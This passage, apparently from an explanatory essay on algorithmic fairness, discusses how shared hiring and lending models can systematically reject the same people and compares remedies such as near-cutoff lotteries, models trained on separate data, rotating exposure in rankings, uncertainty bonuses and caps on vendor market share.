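|---|---|---|
| Good candidates among the 250 interviewed | 200 (80%) | 194 (77.5%) |
| People with no interview after one application each | 750 | 750 |
| After two | 750 | 688 |
| After four | 750 | 641 |
| After ten | 750 | 625 |

With the lottery, each employer loses about six good candidates. After four applications, it reduces systemic rejection by about 15%. The bottom 625 applicants gain nothing, however often they apply. Each employer also has to hold its own draw, because a shared one would reject the same people everywhere.

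The loss can be smaller with real data. In Swiss unemployment records, Jain and colleagues found that a similar lottery for half the places in a support programme reduced the share going to people who would stay unemployed for at least a year by only 0.8%. They also tried selecting lottery entrants by training 11 models on random halves of the data. People selected by all 11 models got a place, and those selected by only some entered the lottery. With one type of model, this put about a third of the places into the lottery, and the loss was 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for a lottery of the same size among people near the line. In the hospital simulations, the loss was between zero and about two points with a lottery for a quarter of the places, and up to about five with a lottery for half of them.

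A lottery does much less to narrow the gap between groups. The earlier rule, which puts B 0.2 standard deviations behind, admits the top 5% of A and has an impact ratio of 0.65. If it instead admitted everyone who scores as high as the top 2.5% of A, and gave a 50% chance to anyone below that who reaches the top 7.5% of A, it would still admit 5% of A, but the impact ratio would rise only to 0.66.

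Some people will also find a lottery unfair. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects to drawing lots between a patient who will die without a medicine and one who will only lose a finger. Limiting the draw to near-ties largely avoids that problem. Jain and colleagues would not use lotteries in criminal justice at all, because a court should judge each defendant separately instead of comparing one with another.

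### Models that fail on different people

Giving each employer its own model seems simpler than a lottery, but models trained on the same records tend to reject the same people. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) find that models trained on one dataset can sometimes fail together as rarely as models trained on separate datasets, depending on where the mistakes come from.

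Some mistakes come from gaps in the data. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is qualified but has an unusual career history, and the shared records cover 1,000 people. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the records include nobody with that history. If they include nobody, every model trained on them may reject such applicants, however many models there are. The chance falls to 5% with 3,000 records and 0.7% with 5,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data.

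Other mistakes come from chance events in training, such as the random numbers that set a model's starting point. Retraining on the same records can then help. Their proof covers training methods that are stable in a particular sense. If you train two models on different samples but use the same random numbers, the two must agree about any given person with a probability of at least 1 − ρ. Let q be the chance that one model misjudges that person, and suppose it is below one half. Then k models trained on the same records with fresh random numbers will all misjudge that person with a probability of at most

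(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

This holds for at least a share 1 − √ρ of the datasets the developer might have drawn. If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, then for at least 90% of datasets, three models will all fail the person together at most 0.8% of the time.

Stable methods of this kind need a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues consider it more practical to split the records and train a separate model on each part. Each model is weaker, but two models trained on separate halves can fail together on the same case less often than one model trained on everything fails. The proof assumes that some available rule makes no mistakes, which is unrealistic in hiring or lending. Splitting also doesn't help if past decisions biased the records, since both halves will contain the same bias.

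The opposite approach is to combine the separate models into one, as in the averaged ranking that Hedden and Raghavan simulated. A combined model could reproduce the separate models' decisions, so in principle it never has to do worse. In their simulations, the typical error in one firm's estimate was half as large as the spread in candidates' true quality. Averaging ten such estimates reduces the error to about a sixth of that spread if the errors are unrelated, but it does not reduce any bias the estimates share.

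Researchers doubt that firms would manage to build a combined model in practice. One firm's model might use a personality test and another's might use social media posts, and a central developer might not think it worth collecting both. A combined model also gives every firm the same ranking of applicants, so an applicant who falls below the cutoff at one firm falls below it at the others. It therefore suits a market with a fixed number of jobs better than one in which applicants must reach at least one firm's pass mark.

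### Sharing attention over time

A site that ranks people doesn't have to show every user the same order. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, propose that the attention each person receives over many searches should be proportional to that person's relevance. Let Aᵢ be the total attention that person i has received and Rᵢ the total relevance, measured on a common scale. For each new search, the site picks the order that makes

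Σ |Aᵢ − Rᵢ|

as small as possible, without letting the quality of the list drop below a set minimum.

For the six software engineers described earlier, a simple version would put the three men first in one search and the three women first in the next. Each group's average exposure would then be 0.55, instead of 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women. By the quality measure that Biega and colleagues use, the women-first list is 1.4% worse than the original, so the average loss over both searches is 0.7%. Singh and Joachims reported a loss of 0.4% for their version of the example.

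Taking turns also weakens feedback. If the booking site had alternated between its two plumbers, both would have received about the same number of early bookings, and a lead of 0.01 points could not have grown.

However, proportional attention is only as fair as the relevance scores. If the scores understate B's relevance by 10%, B gets about 10% less attention than it should. Biega and colleagues suggest equal attention where a platform suspects a bias it can't confidently correct. *What's in a Query* (2025) also describes fair ranking as an average over a series of searches. That average could look fair even if B's members came first mainly in searches for badly paid jobs.

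Another way to weaken feedback is to favour people on whom the software has little data. Suppose it estimates one applicant's quality at 70, give or take 3, and another's at 68, give or take 8. A rule that ranks people by the top of the range puts the second applicant first, at 76 against 73. Hedden and Raghavan cite Li and colleagues (2026), who used interview and hiring data from a Fortune 500 company and found that a rule of this kind selected a more demographically diverse set of candidates than rules that ranked people by estimated quality alone. However, the employer accepts some weaker candidates now to learn about future ones, which many employers may not want to do.

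### Do recruiters choose more fairly from a fairer list?

A fairer ranking achieves little unless it changes whom people choose. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020), participants acted as employers and chose candidates from ranked lists. An algorithm that adjusted the rankings for gender increased the share of women chosen in almost every condition. Women's share of first choices rose by 17 percentage points when participants were hiring help with moving house, and by 13 points when they were hiring event staff. Ranking order therefore mattered a good deal, although the participants were not real employers.

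Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied real recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works, in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*. The recruiters contacted about 1.35 million candidates for 58,765 jobs. Their own searches produced lists that were fairer by gender than the software's recommendations. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves. This result is more encouraging than that of the résumé-screening experiment, in which a language model's biased recommendations swayed people's decisions.

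This is only indirect evidence about fairer rankings, though. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on how hard the job was to fill, so the jobs in each set may have differed. Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, which many employers don't do. It doesn't know who was hired. Kaya and Bogers cite another study in which people chose from gender-balanced lists. Balancing the lists reduced bias in some professions, but not in those where people strongly preferred one gender.

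### Limiting one vendor's share

Creel and Hellman suggest making it illegal for one company, or its algorithm, to dominate hiring or lending across a sector. Suppose every employer uses the same vendor, which rejects half of all applicants. If a cap on market share splits the market between two vendors with that rejection rate, and their scores are unrelated, 25% of applicants are rejected by both. If the scores have a correlation of 0.65, which Kim and colleagues estimated for the errors of language models from different companies, 36% are rejected by both.

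Capping each vendor's market share is a crude way to get independent decisions, because two vendors can build on the same language model or the same records, while one vendor can offer many different models, as pymetrics did. A cap also forces some employers to leave the best vendor. If that vendor's model has no group gap and every rival's has a gap of three points, limiting it to a quarter of the market raises the average gap from zero to 2.25 points. Each vendor would also hold fewer records, so small biases would be harder to detect. If the number of jobs is fixed, a cap changes which people are left without a job but not how many.

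The table shows which of the ways a small bias can become a large gap each remedy addresses. Only reducing the bias lessens the harm that comes from applying the rule to many cases, because the other remedies don't change how many cases it is applied to.

| Remedy | Routes it weakens | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate model with a smaller gap | Volume, cut-offs, repetition and feedback | Needs data on group membership; can't remove a bias that all the models share |
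| Lottery near the line | Shared rules; cut-offs only slightly | Up to about five points of accuracy in these examples |
| Models trained on separate data | Shared rules | More data, or weaker individual models |
| Combined model | Shared rules, by averaging out unrelated biases | Someone must produce the separate estimates; everyone gets the same list |
| Shared exposure | Cut-offs in ranked lists, feedback | Slightly less relevant lists when scores are close, much less relevant when they aren't |
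| Extra credit for uncertainty | Feedback | Some weaker choices at first |
| Cap on a vendor's share | Shared rules | May push employers to worse models; makes small biases harder to detect |
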